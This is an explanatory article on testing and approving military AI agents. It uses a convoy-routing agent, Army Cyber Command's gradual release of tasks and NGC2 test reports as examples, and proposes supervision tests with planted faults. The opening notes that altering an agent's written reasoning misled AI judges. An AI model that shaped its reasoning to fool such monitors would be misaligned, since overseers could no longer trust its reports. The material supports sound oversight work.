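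Testers can also check an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of only the result, since an agent can reach a safe route by faulty reasoning. People can't read thousands of these sequences, so developers use AI models to judge them. In one study that the review cites, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but left its actions the same, and the judge's false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider AI judges better for finding cases to review more closely than for certifying a system.

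Enforceable limits, such as "no convoy on a closed road", are easier to test because separate software can check definitively whether the agent obeys them. Without such a checker, developers can claim only that the agent will obey the limit with a stated probability, because its behaviour varies from run to run.

Testers can measure that variation by repeating one task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Suppose the agent picks the main road in 45 of 50 runs and the northern road in 5. At that rate, a single test would have a 90% chance of showing the main road, in which case the brigade might never learn that the agent sometimes picks the northern one.

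When agents work together, testers can plant an error in one agent's output and trace it through the others. Cemri and colleagues' (2025) list of 14 ways teams of agents fail could help testers choose which errors to plant. The review also recommends retesting the team whenever an agent joins or leaves, even if the new agent has passed its own tests.

### Approval with an expiry date

No test range can fully reproduce the memory an agent will have after a month of war, so some of the evidence has to come from operational use. Richard and colleagues therefore treat approval to field a system as a decision the responsible authority has to keep making. Each approval would state when it expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

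The convoy agent's approval might last 30 days. It would end sooner if the developer changed the model, the brigade connected a new data source, or the fighting moved to another district. To avoid a full review of every small update, the authority could approve a limited range of changes in advance, as the US regulator does for some medical devices.

A change in behaviour could also end the approval. The brigade could keep a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests, and give both that copy and the agent in the field a sample of each week's real requests. If their answers began to differ, someone would have to find out why. The difference might be harmless, since the agent in the field may have learned that a bridge is down.

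A monitor should compare an agent's success rate with its original rate, because comparing each week only with the one before can miss a slow decline. If an alarm goes off when the success rate drops by 5 points in a week, an agent that loses 2 points a week will never trigger it, even though its success rate will fall from 95% to 75% in ten weeks.

Expiry dates have a military drawback, because an approval could run out during a battle. The authority could plan for this by letting the agent continue in a smaller role, such as listing road conditions without recommending a route. Staff would also need to stay in practice at planning convoys by hand.

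### Army Cyber Command's gradual release of tasks

US Army Cyber Command decides task by task how much its agents can do alone. Its Task Force Lexington started in April 2026 with agents for a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk. Each agent has the same work role as a human. Staff watch the agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). As of October, a human was still in the loop for all the work.

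This approach is sensible because each decision concerns one task, and a record of that task is relevant evidence. Staff retrain an agent when their daily checks show a need, which makes the record harder to use because the earlier results describe a different system. After each retraining, the board should restart its count of error-free tasks, or at least have the agent repeat a good sample of the old ones.

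The record is also only as reliable as the checks on the agent's work. Lt. Gen. Eubank, the head of the command, said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 130 working days, so if checking took even a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, it would take 13 working days, more than six times as long as the agent needed. A daily check of such work would have to rely on samples or summaries. A clean record could then mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the reviewers missed them. Neither MeriTalk nor Ceder reports what results the board requires, or whether it tests the reviewers.

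What tests can establish will matter more as agents start to act on their own. Through Project Griffin, the Army aims to build agents that detect intruders on its networks and respond within limits that human operators set. Setting these limits is a form of pre-authorisation. A wrong response could cut off a unit that needs the network.

### What official test reports cover

Public test reports contain little about how well people supervise command systems. The Army's main new command system is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which includes the shared data layer that the 4th Infantry Division has been testing. NGC2 replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace. It can run AI applications but is not primarily a team of agents, so its tests mostly show what the Army currently looks for in a command system.

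GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarises the Army Test and Evaluation Command's report on an NGC2 event in January and February 2026. The testers found progress in AI applications, data sharing with allies, and the hardware that supports the software. They judged the communications links resilient and effective, although the event did not fully stress them. Later tests were to cover weak or broken connections and the system's vulnerability to attack. The summary gives no figures for operators' workload or how often they missed the software's mistakes, though the Army's full report may.

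In July the division used NGC2 in a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, with some 10,000 participants and 90 technologies (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). On July 29 the Army announced that it was ready to extend the system across the force. In the official announcement, DVIDS's *Army leaders* (2026), the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized". Some parts may not go forward, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

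The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has no entry for NGC2 among the Army programmes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). That may only be because the report covers the year to September 2025, and the NGC2 events had barely begun by then.

An unfavourable test result does not necessarily delay a command system. In 2021 DOT&E found that the Army's older command-post software was effective but not suitable for operations, because of problems with reliability, training and usability. The Army approved it for fielding in January 2022, according to DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment (CPCE)*. Tests in fiscal year 2024 did not provide enough information for DOT&E to reassess the software.

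Missing evidence doesn't necessarily delay a system either. In 2024 the Air Force's testers did not collect the data that DOT&E needed to judge a planning system's effectiveness, suitability or resistance to cyber attack, but the Air Force approved full deployment that December. An imperfect system can be worth fielding, for instance if the one it replaces is worse, but the approval should then state which claims lack evidence.

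The office's annual report describes surveys as "often the only means" of evaluating workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys can show whether an officer felt overloaded, but a test of supervision also needs planted mistakes.

### How to test supervision

Suppose the convoy agent moves up to a division headquarters. It proposes 30 movements an hour, and an officer approves or rejects each one. Tests of the software alone show that 1 proposal in 100 is dangerous. The commander will accept at most 1 dangerous movement going ahead per 500 proposals, so officers have to reject at least 80% of the dangerous ones.

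Ten crews could each work three eight-hour shifts with the agent. Evaluators would plant 72 faults among the 7,200 proposals the crews see in total, which matches the agent's real error rate. An officer would encounter a fault roughly every three hours and 20 minutes. The faults should copy mistakes the agent has made. The agent should start with a memory from several weeks of use, and every crew should face an identical copy. Otherwise, evaluators could not tell whether results differed because of the crews or the agents.

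Each crew should also work comparable shifts without the agent, to show whether using it improves on planning by hand. Half the crews should start with the agent and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either method.

The limits in the table are examples. A commander would have to set them before seeing the results.

| Measure | Test | Result that would count against fielding |
|---|---|---|
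| Faults caught | Plant 72 faults over 30 shifts | Crews stop fewer than 65 before the convoy leaves |
| Time to detection | Record when an officer stops each faulty movement | More than a tenth of the catches come too late for a new order to reach the convoy |
| Wrong overrides | Count the sound proposals that officers reject | Supplies arrive later than when staff plan by hand |
| Peak workload | Raise the rate to 120 proposals an hour | The share of faults caught falls below 80% |
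| Lost links | Cut the data feed for 20 minutes without warning | The agent breaks a stored limit, or officers keep approving without noticing that the data are old |
| Change of shift | Plant faults just before and after a handover | New officers catch clearly fewer faults in their first half hour than later |
| Change of echelon | Have the division close a road that its brigades' agents are using | Any agent still proposes the road after a set deadline |

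The minimum is set at 65 catches out of 72, which is above 80%, because the test is a small sample. If crews caught 58 faults, or 81%, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. If they caught 65, evaluators could be fairly confident that the true rate was above 80%, though somewhat less so if a few weak crews accounted for most of the misses.

Average detection times can be misleading. If officers catch nine faults after 1 minute each and the tenth after an hour, the average is about 7 minutes. If convoys leave after 20 minutes, one will have left on a dangerous road before the tenth fault is caught, even though the average is well under 20 minutes. Evaluators should record both when an officer first notices a fault and when they act on it, because unnoticed problems caused the longest delays in the four-drone experiment.

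Evaluators need to count both correct and wrong overrides. If officers approve 99.9% of proposals when 1% are faulty, they catch at most a tenth of the faults. An officer who rejects anything unusual may catch nearly all of them but hold up a lot of ammunition. If crews caught 65 faults and rejected 2% of the sound proposals, about 143 of their 208 rejections would be wrong. That may be acceptable if a second look takes two minutes, but not if each rejection delays a convoy by an hour. Officers should also record their reasons, because a correct rejection made for the wrong reason is partly luck.

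The peak test shows whether people can keep up with the machine's output. An officer who spends 70% of the time reviewing proposals has 84 seconds for each one at the normal rate and 21 seconds at 120 an hour. If performance drops sharply at the higher rate, the division can add officers or cap the rate by having the software hold back less urgent proposals. The approval should then require that staffing level or cap.

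The lost-link and handover tests reveal more when run during heavy work, because in battle links may fail and shifts may change at busy times. At a change of shift, the agent could pass on an inferred "road clear" as if a patrol had reported it, so evaluators would ask the incoming officer what the agent based it on. When the division closes a road, they would measure how long the correction takes to reach every agent, summary and stored plan that depends on that road. Richard and colleagues note that an agent's memory can hold both old and corrected information, and that the agent may not be able to tell which is valid.

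A system that passed all these tests could still fail against an enemy who found a weakness that nobody had planted. The crews would also know they were in a test and might be more alert than usual. The tests would probably make the system look somewhat better than it is, so a failure would be more informative than a pass.

The shifts would fit inside an exercise as long as the one at Fort Irwin in July, which would help answer any objection from Army leaders that such tests take too long. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in July that the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough". Ten crews working in parallel could finish the shifts with the agent in three days and the comparison shifts in another three. At 120 proposals an hour, each crew could complete its share of another 72 faults in six hours. Evaluators would need longer to prepare realistic faults and agree on the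 right answers.
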